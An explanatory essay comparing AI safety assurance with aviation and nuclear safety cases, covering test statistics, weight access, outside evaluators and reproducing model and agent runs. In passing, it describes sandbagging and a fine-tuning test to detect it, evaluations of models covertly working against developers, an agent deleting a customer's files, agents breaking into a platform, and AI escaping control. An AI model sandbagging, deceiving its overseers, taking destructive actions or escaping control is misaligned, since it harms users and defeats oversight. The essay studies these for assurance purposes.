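# Features that could make AI safety assurance more trustworthy than engineering assurance

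## How engineers justify a claim that a system is safe

Safety assurance is the evidence and argument that a developer offers to justify confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Makers of aircraft, reactors and railway signals have practised it for decades, and a regulator usually examines the result before a product enters service. Developers of large AI models began borrowing these methods around 2024. They lack much of what the older industries rely on, but an AI model is a computer file, so whoever holds it can copy, rerun and change it in ways that nobody can with a jet engine. These abilities might make safety claims about AI systems better founded than those about aircraft.

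Engineers usually justify a claim that a system is safe with a safety case, a written argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces safety cases to the UK nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. Regulators moved from checking compliance with rules to setting goals, because they reasoned that the people who build and run a plant are best placed to work out how to meet the goals. The offshore oil and railway industries adopted safety cases later, after disasters in the 1980s.

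According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), a safety case has four components. The scope specifies the system and the conditions of use. The objectives define "safe enough", sometimes with a number. In the paper's sketch for an AI model, the yearly chance of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more has to stay below one in ten million. The evidence consists of material such as test results and outside reviews, and the argument explains why this evidence is sufficient. A safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe, so a gap in the argument counts against the developer.

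### Four supports for a claim about an aircraft

Safety objectives in aviation can be very demanding. Under *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on the systems of large aircraft, no single fault may cause a failure that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The average probability of such a failure should also be on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less.

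The billion comes from rough arithmetic that British officials did for Concorde in the 1960s. They took the rate of severe accidents as about one per million flight hours and guessed that the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of them, which gave a ceiling of one per ten million hours. Then they assumed that the systems could cause a catastrophe in at most a hundred ways and divided by a hundred, which gave one per billion hours for each. The FAA still treats the number as a guideline, and a calculation that meets it is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

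To support claims this strong, engineers draw on physical failure models, component tests, operating history and independent certification.

A failure model is a tested account of how and when a thing fails. The standard example is the fatigue curve, which relates the size of a repeated load to the number of cycles a metal part survives. Engineers use it to predict the part's life under untested loads. Regulators still want the prediction checked on real hardware. The FAA's *Fatigue Evaluation of Structure* (1998) required manufacturers to show through full-scale fatigue tests that widespread cracking will not occur within the intended service life. The FAA's *Damage Tolerance and Fatigue Evaluation of Structure* (2011) covers the "limit of validity", the number of flights or hours beyond which the engineering data no longer support the maintenance programme.

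A failure model needs more than a formula that fits past data. Richard Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Rogers Commission's 1986 report on the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger, gives an example. Hot gas had been eroding the O-rings, the rubber seals in the joints of the booster rockets, and engineers used a mathematical model to predict how deep the erosion would go. The model assumed that erosion varied as the 0.58 power of heat because that exponent best fit data on a similar material, though some of those data points were twice the value of the fitted curve. Nobody understood why erosion was worse on some flights than on others, so the formula gave little reason for confidence about the next flight.

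In Feynman's account of how aircraft engines are usually developed, engineers first establish the properties and limits of the materials, then design and test single parts such as bearings, and only then assemble the engine. This exposes most serious problems while tests are still cheap and makes the remaining failures easier to isolate. Analysts then combine the failure rates from component tests in a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of smaller failures that could cause a catastrophe. In an invented example, if two control channels each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours.

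That multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. Losing a power supply could disable both channels, which would be a common-cause failure, where one cause defeats several safeguards at once. The FAA therefore counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. It also concedes that data on component failure rates are typically too imprecise for accurate estimates, and wants analysts to err on the side of caution.

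Operating history is the record of a system's use in service, including its failures and how much it was used without failing. Engineers can calculate a failure rate directly from this record. For the Shuttle's boosters, the range safety officer looked at all earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets and found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs, because the total included the early flights on which engineers find and fix design errors. One system's history can also support a claim about another, but only if the two are closely similar. A manufacturer that cites the service record of older equipment has to identify how the new equipment differs and explain to the FAA why the record still applies.

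Independent certification means that someone other than the developer decides whether the safety case is good enough. An aircraft manufacturer presents evidence that it has met the requirements, and the FAA decides whether it has. An organisation can also apply this principle internally. The Shuttle programme had a separate group that tested the flight software as if it were a customer and took an adversarial attitude towards the developers. Feynman, who was scathing about much else at NASA, judged this checking to be of the highest quality. Only about six unexpected errors had appeared at that stage in the programme's history up to then, and staff studied the origin of such errors carefully.

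These supports all depend on engineers understanding the system. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) say the central tenet of the traditional approach is that engineers must understand almost completely how the system works, what its hazards are and how the design deals with them. They mean this to cover nuclear shutdown systems as well as flight controls. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) similarly argue that aircraft are safe to deploy because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that the absence of crashes in testing is only one part of the argument.

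### Engineering assurance fails too

People do not always follow this method. Working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while management put it at about 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that at management's rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. Part of the trouble was that NASA habitually treated past success as proof of safety. When an O-ring eroded a third of the way to the depth at which a test ring had failed, officials claimed a safety factor of three, although the design allowed for no erosion.

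Safety cases have a mixed reputation. The review of the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan drew attention to how they can become mere paperwork, as Habli and colleagues acknowledge. There is little empirical evidence that safety cases make systems safer, though Buhl and colleagues note that most practitioners consider them effective. A fair comparison therefore sets AI practice against engineering as people actually do it, including their lapses.

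### What a run of successes can show

Developers of AI systems rely heavily on tests, and the "rule of three" is the standard way to judge how much a set of tests with no failures can prove.

Suppose that a system fails on any one trial with probability p. It passes a single trial with probability 1 − p, and passes n independent trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. After n passes the true p might be zero, or it might be small and the testers lucky. The convention is to reject any value of p so large that a clean run would have had less than a 5% chance. The boundary lies where

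(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So n × p ≈ 3, and the 95% upper bound is

p ≈ 3/n

For n = 3,000, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000 (0.000998 without the approximation). This is not an estimate of the rate. If the true rate were higher than 1 in 1,000, a run of 3,000 passes would occur less than one time in twenty.

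The derivation needs three assumptions, and each can fail without anyone noticing. First, the trials must be independent. A tester who rewords each of thirty questions a hundred times has 3,000 trials, but the answers to rewordings of the same question will tend to be right or wrong together. Second, the bound applies to real use only if the system stays the same and the mix of situations it meets there, which engineers call the operational profile, matches the mix in the test. Third, the testers must notice every failure. If their checks catch only half, the upper bound on the true failure rate doubles to 1 in 500.

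Medical researchers use the same bound. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, describes it as required for putting an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that never appeared in a trial. When a study reports that a drug caused no serious harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to check how thoroughly the investigators looked for harm, how many patients they followed, and for how long.

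The rule explains why nobody certifies an airliner by test flights alone. Aviation's target is at most one failure in a billion hours, and showing by testing that an aircraft meets it would take three billion hours without a failure. Bloomfield and Rushby use a looser criterion that requires about one billion hours, which is still around 115,000 years of testing, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running continuously. Engineers have to get the rest of their confidence from knowledge of the design.

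### Terms for AI systems

The AI systems at issue are mostly language models, neural networks that take in text and produce more of it. A network's weights are the numbers, potentially billions of them, that determine how it turns input into output. Training sets these weights by trial and adjustment. Bloomfield and Rushby see this as the root of the difficulty, because the inner workings stay opaque and nobody can give the kind of reasons for the system's behaviour that traditional assurance requires.

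Sampling is the step that turns the network's calculations into text. The network assigns a probability to each possible next fragment, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. A model version is a particular set of weights that a developer puts into use. Retraining produces a new version, and evidence about the old version may not apply to the new one.

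An agent is a language model that acts through tools over many steps, for example by running programs or editing files. Its transcript records the inputs, reasoning text, actions and results of a run. The reasoning text, which the model writes before it answers or acts, is called the chain of thought. It is useful evidence, but it may not be an accurate account of what produced the answer.

### The claimed advantages and the deficits

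Six features of these systems could give AI developers evidence that engineers cannot get:

- Weight access: the developer holds the entire system, down to the last number, and can copy it at will.
- Reproducibility: given the same weights, inputs and random choices, a developer can in principle repeat a run exactly.
- Cheap reruns: an investigator can restart a failed run thousands of times, or restart it with one thing changed.
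- Automated testing: software can write, run and grade the tests, so the number of trials depends mainly on the computing budget.
- Interpretability: researchers have methods that explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations, at least in part.
- Fast patching: a developer who hosts the model can correct a failure for every user within days, with anything from a new instruction or filter to retraining.

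However, AI safety assurance has two disadvantages. No failure model predicts how a neural network will behave in untested conditions the way a fatigue curve does for metal. Operating histories are also short, because a model version may be in use for only months before another replaces it.

Traditional assurance practitioners tend to see the deficits as serious. Bloomfield and Rushby consider near-complete understanding of AI components infeasible, and prefer to surround them with simpler "guards" that engineers can assure by conventional means. Feakins and colleagues object that current safety cases for advanced AI mostly argue that a system is safe because its developer found nothing wrong with it at deployment. They say no other safety-critical industry would accept that argument as sufficient.

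"More trustworthy" can mean that a system fails less often, or that the estimate of its failure rate is better justified, whatever that rate is. Of the Shuttle estimates, the engineers' 1 in 100 was by far the more alarming, but it was also the more credible. The question about the six advantages concerns justification. An AI system could fail much more often than an airliner's controls, and its developer could still have better grounds for its estimated failure rate and be able to demonstrate them to an outsider.

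## Full access to a model's weights

Copies of a model's weights are identical, so testers can examine exactly the weights that are deployed. An aircraft manufacturer can load a test airframe until it cracks, but each airframe that carries passengers has its own flaws in the metal and its own history of repairs. Model weights are also easy to store. At two bytes per weight, a model with 100 billion weights takes up about 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive.

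Anyone with a model's weights can run destructive tests on one copy while another stays in service. They can record every value the network computes between input and output, whereas a bridge engineer gets readings only where someone has attached a gauge. They can also change any part of the network. For example, a researcher can set one component's output to zero, see what the model does without it, and then restore it, whereas engineers would not remove a load-bearing beam from a bridge in use to test its effect.

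Researchers can also compare two versions of a model, such as those from before and after safety training. Subtracting one set of weights from the other produces only a list of billions of small differences, so researchers usually learn more by running both versions on the same inputs and seeing where their answers differ.

### Training a copy to bring out a hidden ability

Developers sometimes argue that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous skill, such as finding security holes in software. Suppose that a model solves only 5% of a set of such tasks. It may lack the skill. It may also have refused to help, misread the instructions, or deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. Fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on chosen examples, can help to tell these apart. In an invented example with 200 tasks, the test would go like this:

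1. The tester copies the weights and leaves the original alone.
2. The tester sets aside 100 tasks for the final test and writes worked solutions to the other 100.
3. The copy reads one of the solved tasks and assigns a probability to each successive fragment of the worked solution. The software adds up the negative logarithms of these probabilities. The total, called the loss L, is high when the copy gave the correct solution a low probability.
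4. For each weight w, the software calculates how much the loss would change if w rose slightly, written ∂L/∂w. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss: new w = w − η × ∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step.
5. After repeating steps 3 and 4 over all the solved tasks, the tester runs the copy on the 100 tasks that it has never seen.

If fine-tuning on 100 examples raises the score from 5% to 60%, the model probably already had the ability, because so few examples are unlikely to teach a difficult skill from nothing. A careful tester would check this by giving the same training to a model known to lack the skill. If that model improves just as much, the training taught the skill and the original low score was accurate. To check whether fine-tuning can uncover a hidden ability at all, the tester can train another copy of the model to fail the tasks unless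 the prompt contains a password, then see whether fine-tuning restores its score without the password.

A large jump in the copy's score after training is much more informative than no jump, because the score may stay low if the ability is absent, the training was too short, or the examples were poor. The test is harder to run for skills beyond the testers' own, since they can't write the worked solutions. They then have to reward the copy's own successful attempts, and if the copy never makes a serious attempt, there is nothing to reward.

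Step 4 requires the weights. Someone who can only send questions to the model cannot do it, although the developer could run the training on their behalf.

### The "white box" argument

In 2023 the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose used this kind of access to argue for optimism about AI in general. Their essay was called "AI is easy to control", and Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, wrote one of the main replies. The argument goes roughly as follows:

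1. Neural networks are "white boxes": developers can read and change anything inside them at almost no cost.
2. Nobody can do this to a human or an animal. Parents, teachers and animal trainers have to work from outside, with rewards, punishments and persuasion.
3. These cruder methods still work reasonably well.
4. AI systems should therefore be easier to control than humans or animals.

Pope and Belrose extended this to AI systems more capable than people, because each generation of controllable systems could help to control the next.

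Byrnes doubted that being able to read a network helps much in understanding it. Byrnes thought it might take decades of work to explain satisfactorily why a language model reliably answers "apple" and not "banana" to a certain prompt. Every number that went into the answer is available, but the numbers are not labelled. Kaj Sotala, a commenter on the post, was more hopeful, expecting a fairly rigorous toolkit for such questions in less than a decade if developers did not keep switching to different kinds of network.

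Other critics worried that research into a network's internals might show developers how to make it more capable before showing them how to make it safe. When a system first had a real opportunity to escape human control, developers would also have to rely on their first theory of how such systems behave, which nobody would have tested in that situation. First theories in science often fail in new conditions, and developers might not get a second attempt if this one failed.

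Belrose replied to Byrnes that the argument rests on "white-box optimization", in which developers adjust the network's weights directly. Step 4 above is an example, and it works even if nobody knows what any particular weight does. Byrnes had also pointed out that a future system might keep learning while in use, as a brain does, so the results of experiments on an earlier version might no longer apply. Belrose proposed including the learning in the experiments. She added that developers can stop a system's reasoning at any point or return it to an earlier state.

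This is a reasonable defence of a claim about control, but a safety case needs evidence that the system is safe. Adjusting the weights directly makes a network better at whatever training rewards, and training may reward the wrong things. Sam Marks, another commenter on the post, accepted that developers have these advantages but worried that training might favour answers that look good to human evaluators over answers that are good. If so, a developer could have complete control over the weights and still not know what training had produced.

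White-box access also doesn't provide the near-complete understanding that Bloomfield and Rushby ask for, but it does allow better experiments than engineers can usually run, such as the fine-tuning test. Belrose's more modest point, that researchers can run many controlled experiments on an AI system, therefore seems the most useful one for assurance. It is strongest for models whose weights stay fixed between releases.

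### Grades of access for outsiders

So far the tester has been the developer. An outsider who wants to check claims about an AI model, as the FAA does for aircraft, first needs access to it, and there are several grades:

| Access | What the outsider gets | What the outsider can check | What the outsider still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query only | The ability to send inputs and read outputs | Whether the system misbehaves on particular inputs | Whether a low score hides an ability |
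| Partial internals | Some internal data, such as the raw chain of thought or the probabilities behind each output | Whether the reasoning text mentions the test, and how confident the model was in its answer | Whatever lies outside the data on offer |
| Full weights | The file, or the power to run any experiment on it | Hidden abilities, through fine-tuning, and the effect of changing any part | How the developer trained the model, and what other models it has |
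| Training data and staff | Training records, internal documents and interviews | Whether the developer's account of its training and testing is accurate | Whether anyone has withheld or falsified records |

An outsider can have a later grade of access without the earlier ones. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk that its models would commit sabotage. The non-public evidence Anthropic provided for the review consisted of internal materials, written answers to METR's questions and interviews with key employees. By contrast, OpenAI says that when it and Anthropic tested each other's models that summer, each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly released models.

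The most detailed proposal for matching access to confidence comes from Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They define four "AI Assurance Levels":

- Limited assurance takes weeks or a few months. Auditors query several versions of one system, read its chain of thought and can switch off its safety filters.
- Moderate assurance takes months at least. Auditors get partial access to the internals, samples of the training logs and interviews with staff, and they rerun some of the company's own tests.
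- High assurance takes years, with full access to all models and the authority to examine any area of concern.
- Very high assurance adds continuous checks that are meant to detect active deception by the company.

In January 2026 the authors considered limited assurance the highest level in current practice and thought moderate assurance would be feasible by mid-2026. They said high and very high assurance were not yet feasible. Audits at the lower two levels can catch honest mistakes but are less likely to catch fraud.

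Full access to one model's weights would still leave gaps in an audit. Brundage and colleagues point out that the same weights can behave differently with different instructions, filters or tools. A company also runs many models at once, so auditors could find the public flagship well controlled but miss a riskier model that only employees use. Auditors also need to confirm that the model they tested is the one in service, and the paper suggests comparing statistical signatures of the two.

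Companies have a serious reason to limit access to a model's weights. The weights are so useful because they can be copied perfectly, but that also means a thief could copy them and run the model without its safety filters. Aircraft inspection doesn't carry this risk, because an FAA inspector can't copy the aircraft.

METR (2026) tries to reduce this risk by sorting its information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest levels, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with. But attackers target evaluators too. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys. The key worked only for public models, and METR believed the attackers had not reached any sensitive information.

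### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, Anthropic promised to bring independent evaluators into the company with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same.

Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive this access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. The architecture specifies how the weights combine to produce an output, so METR presumably has to run its experiments through Anthropic's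 tools.

METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require it to remove information in narrow categories that the two agreed on in advance, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that METR was the only evaluator with this level of access. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need permission to publish.

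Anthropic had named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture was a less independent choice, because Anthropic pays for the work and the two companies already run a joint business group. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

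OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, gives the terms:

- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. It gets saved versions of the model from during the run, along with training transcripts and monitoring records.
- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
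- Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will study the models' internals, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

METR can compare saved versions of the model with the training records to investigate whether training rewarded misbehaviour, which would be very hard to establish by questioning the finished model.

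Still, the terms give assessors much less access than an employee has. Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what it learns from staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may say when OpenAI has declined. thezvi also notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

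OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment is narrower than the one METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The company told its critics that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

These restrictions affect the value of a clean result, which depends on what the testers sampled. An evaluator who finds nothing wrong in the files and interviews that a company selected has learned little about the rest of the company.

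### How much confidence reaches the public

Access to a model and its developer makes it possible to gather evidence, but outsiders can rely on that evidence only if someone independent is allowed to gather it. A METR report from 5 November 2026, separate from the embedded programme, is a good test of this. METR spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff to study how fast its models are improving, and estimated that the pace was roughly twice that of a year earlier.

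METR's access mattered. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR had read the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and said the public version understated the acceleration. METR's estimate was also higher than one Anthropic had published, because METR included models the company had not yet released.

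Readers of the report are in a weaker position. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the removals, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

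Redactions can be less damaging than this. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report.

Relying on METR's judgment is still better than relying on the developer's. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations and has been willing to disagree in public. In May 2026, it found that a section of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the section relied on a small and poorly framed survey of staff (METR 2026). However, METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* says that AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. An evaluator that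 needs a company's permission for its next project has some reason to stay on good terms with that company.

Open-weight models avoid this dependence because their developers publish the weights. Any laboratory with enough hardware can fine-tune a copy to look for hidden abilities, and a rival laboratory can repeat the experiment on the same weights. METR has evaluated several models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek without the company's involvement. But publishing the weights does not give outsiders access to the training records or the staff. However thoroughly they test a model, they still have to trust the developer about how it was made.

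## Reproducing a model's behaviour exactly

A language model's failure ought to be easier to repeat than the failure of a turbine blade, since a blade that has broken in flight can't be made to break again. The model's weights stay the same from one request to the next, and it computes an answer through a long series of multiplications and additions. The same weights, input and arithmetic should therefore always produce the same output. An investigator could then repeat a failure at will, and an outsider could rerun a developer's safety test and expect the same result.

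In practice, identical requests often get different answers, even with every deliberate source of randomness switched off.

### Why identical requests get different answers

The most obvious cause of variation between runs is random sampling, in which the software uses the network's scores to pick each token (a word or part of a word). A setting called temperature controls how strongly the software favours the most probable tokens, and at temperature zero it always picks the top one. At higher temperatures, the software can still repeat its choices by reusing the same seed, the number that starts a pseudo-random number generator, because the same seed always produces the same sequence of random-looking numbers.

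Answers vary at temperature zero too, and part of the reason is rounding. Computers usually store these numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and drops the rest. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 study by an AI company, gives this example, in which 1e20 means 10^20:

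(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

In exact arithmetic both lines equal 0.1. But writing 10^20 + 0.1 in full takes 22 digits, and the usual format keeps about 16, so on the first line the 0.1 is lost before the subtraction. On the second line the two large numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 is kept. The study also added eight numbers, whose exact total is zero, in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all very close to zero.

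Rounding would not make results vary if the additions always happened in the same order. Graphics processors run many calculations at once and may finish them in any order. Thinking Machines Lab argues that, contrary to a common explanation, this is mostly not why language models' results vary, because the operations that produce text don't depend on which calculation finishes first. Repeating one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor gives bit-for-bit identical results.

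The main cause is server load. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch because this is much faster than processing them one at a time. The software splits long sums differently depending on the batch size, which changes the order of the additions. One user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment, although the content of their requests doesn't affect it.

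### Removing the variation

Most of these rounding differences are too small to change which token ranks first, but they can when two tokens are nearly tied. Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, at temperature zero, and collected 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City".

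The company then replaced the relevant operations with "batch-invariant" versions, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. The fix slowed the software. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short requests took 26 seconds without the fix, 55 seconds with it, and 42 seconds after some optimisation.

A single changed token can alter everything after it, because the model generates each token from the text so far. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's answers when it handled one request at a time with its answers to the same requests under normal load. The first few hundred tokens often matched, but after the first difference, most pairs of answers had almost no further stretch in common. This hardly matters in a short biography, but an agent's output includes commands, and one different token may make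 it act on a different file.

Engineers have since tried to make exact reproduction more efficient. SGLang, a program for serving open-weight models, gained a deterministic mode within weeks. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% and recommends the mode mainly for debugging. Giving one user a reproducible answer can also slow responses for others. Gond and colleagues found that eleven requests run together produced 931 tokens per second when all were ordinary, but 415 when one needed a reproducible answer. *CoRun* (2026) measured losses of up to 74% from batch-invariant operations.

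*LLM-42* and *CoRun* propose alternative ways to reproduce a model's behaviour exactly. *LLM-42* generates text normally, rechecks recent tokens in fixed-size blocks, and rolls back wherever the results don't match. More than half of the requests never needed a rollback. *CoRun* pads batches to a standard shape, because most operations give a token the same result anywhere in a batch of the same shape.

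Deterministic modes do not always give identical results. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the modes in SGLang and in vLLM, another widely used serving program. They varied the batch size, how the server split long prompts, and how it reused stored results, and checked whether the scores behind each token matched to the last bit. On one model, three of the four configurations passed every test. On a second model, all four showed mismatches in every category, and vLLM's mode failed all 90 comparisons in which prompts were split differently. A mismatch in the scores may not change the words, but it means the mode cannot guarantee an exact rerun.

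Qin and colleagues built their own serving program, whose outputs matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. They also produced a machine-checked proof that the outputs will always match as long as the hardware and settings stay the same and the compiler works correctly. The program generates text faster than vLLM's deterministic mode, but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic mode and the normal mode of either.

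So a developer with its own servers can get exact reruns of a model if it is willing to pay for them. Customers of a hosted model cannot count on exact reruns. OpenAI offers a seed setting but promises only a "best effort" at repeatable outputs. When the seed, the other settings and a code identifying the server configuration all match, it expects outputs to "mostly be identical". Microsoft, which also hosts OpenAI's models, warns that some variation is "not uncommon" even then. The seed setting may also be withdrawn. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a user reports that one of the company's interfaces marks the setting as deprecated and another lacks it. According to the model marketplace OpenRouter, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature setting, so customers using that model cannot choose temperature zero.

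### From one answer to an agent's run

A deterministic mode makes future runs repeatable, but it does not reproduce a failure that has already happened under ordinary load, since the developer is unlikely to have recorded the exact batches. However, a language model works from the text it is given, so an investigator can feed the transcript back in and restore the model's earlier state almost exactly, apart from rounding differences.

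An agent's surroundings are harder to restore. By the time the agent fails, it may have edited files, started programs, read websites and sent messages to other agents. To resume the run from that point, the investigator has to restore all of these, along with things such as the clock and any half-finished processes. A website may have changed since, and other agents would need restoring too. For tools that the developer controls, the usual method is a snapshot, a saved copy of the environment's state at one moment.

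How closely a replay must match the original run depends on what the investigator wants to know. Exact replay reproduces the run bit for bit, so the investigator can study that particular run. Distributional replay reproduces only how often each outcome occurs over many reruns. For example, if an agent deleted a customer's files, it would delete them again in every exact replay, so exact replays can't show how likely the deletion was. If the agent deletes the files in 30 of 1,000 reruns with fresh randomness, the estimated deletion rate from that starting point is 3%, give or take about one percentage point.

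Distributional replay works badly for rare failures. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, there is about a 90% chance that 1,000 reruns will show no failures, and the investigator may wrongly conclude that the problem has gone away. With exact replay, the investigator can work from a single recorded failure. But testing only in a deterministic mode can also miss some of a model's behaviour. In that mode, Qwen3-235B would have given the same answer about Feynman's birthplace every time, and a tester might never have learned that the ordinary service sometimes gives a different one.

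### Snapshots that agreed with each other but not with the original

A snapshot can look perfect and still fail to reproduce the run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) showed this on a benchmark of agent tasks in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*. They used a script containing the right answers as the agent, instead of a language model, so any variation had to come from the environment.

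The researchers took snapshots at 24 states, covering six subject areas, two levels of difficulty and two stages of a run. They verified each restored copy with a hash, a short code calculated from the snapshot's contents. Matching hashes show that the contents match. The benchmark can simulate unreliable tools by making tool calls fail at random. With this feature off, the copies passed every check.

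They then set the tools to fail 5% or 20% of the time, gave each state its own seed, and counted the states in which two continuations differed:

| Comparison | Differed at 5% tool failure | Differed at 20% tool failure |
|---|---|---|
| Two fresh runs with the same seed | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Live run and a state rebuilt by repeating the recorded steps | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Live run and a restored snapshot | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
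| Five restored copies, compared with each other | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Live run and a snapshot that included the random stream's position | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The snapshots had omitted only the program's position in its sequence of pseudo-random numbers. If the live run had used six numbers by the time of the snapshot, its next tool call would use the seventh, but a restored copy would start again from the same seed and use the first. As a result, different tool calls failed in the copy. Once the researchers saved the position and restored it with everything else, the differences disappeared.

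The hashes could not detect the problem because they covered only what the snapshot contained. Comparing the copies with each other did not detect it either, because all five went back to the first number. They agreed in all 24 states and were often all wrong. This is a common-cause failure, as when two control channels fail because they share a power supply. An earlier experiment without seeds had exposed the fault by accident, because its copies disagreed with each other in 17 states at the lower failure rate and 22 at the higher. Setting a seed made the copies look more reliable but no more faithful to the original. Only a comparison with a separate run, either the live one or one rebuilt from the recorded steps, caught the error.

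The final grades were the same in every condition because the script retried its tool calls until they succeeded. Checking only whether the task succeeded would therefore have missed the divergence. The result suggests that some divergences don't matter, but the researchers did not measure whether this one would change a language model's behaviour. A model might respond to an unexpected tool failure by trying a different approach.

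The experiment was small, and the researchers wrote the snapshot software themselves. They found no differences in 24 states, but by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as about 12%, even if the states had been a random sample, which they were not. Saving the stream's position fixed the known omission but does not prove that nothing else is missing. In a second environment, restoring the database had no effect at first because the program kept using an older copy in memory. The program gave no error message, but a hash check did catch this problem.

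Pakhomov and Nijkamp want anyone who bases a conclusion on replayed runs to publish a "replay certificate", a measured rate of agreement between restored runs and a reference run with nothing changed. For exact replay, the certificate would report how often the two matched when both used the same random numbers. For distributional replay, it would report whether a named measure, such as the success rate, stayed within a margin fixed in advance. That requires repeated runs and a check that the test could have detected a difference. The certificate should also count restorations that failed or never finished. The researchers found no such measurement in earlier work that reran agents to explain their failures.

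They recommend measuring agreement on the service in use. When they sent identical requests with the same seed to a hosted model, none of four comparable calls reproduced the original answer, whereas a system under their own control reproduced all 34. Four calls are very few, and the service may have ignored the seed, but an investigator could not have assumed that the hosted model would reproduce its answers exactly.

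### How much agents vary from run to run

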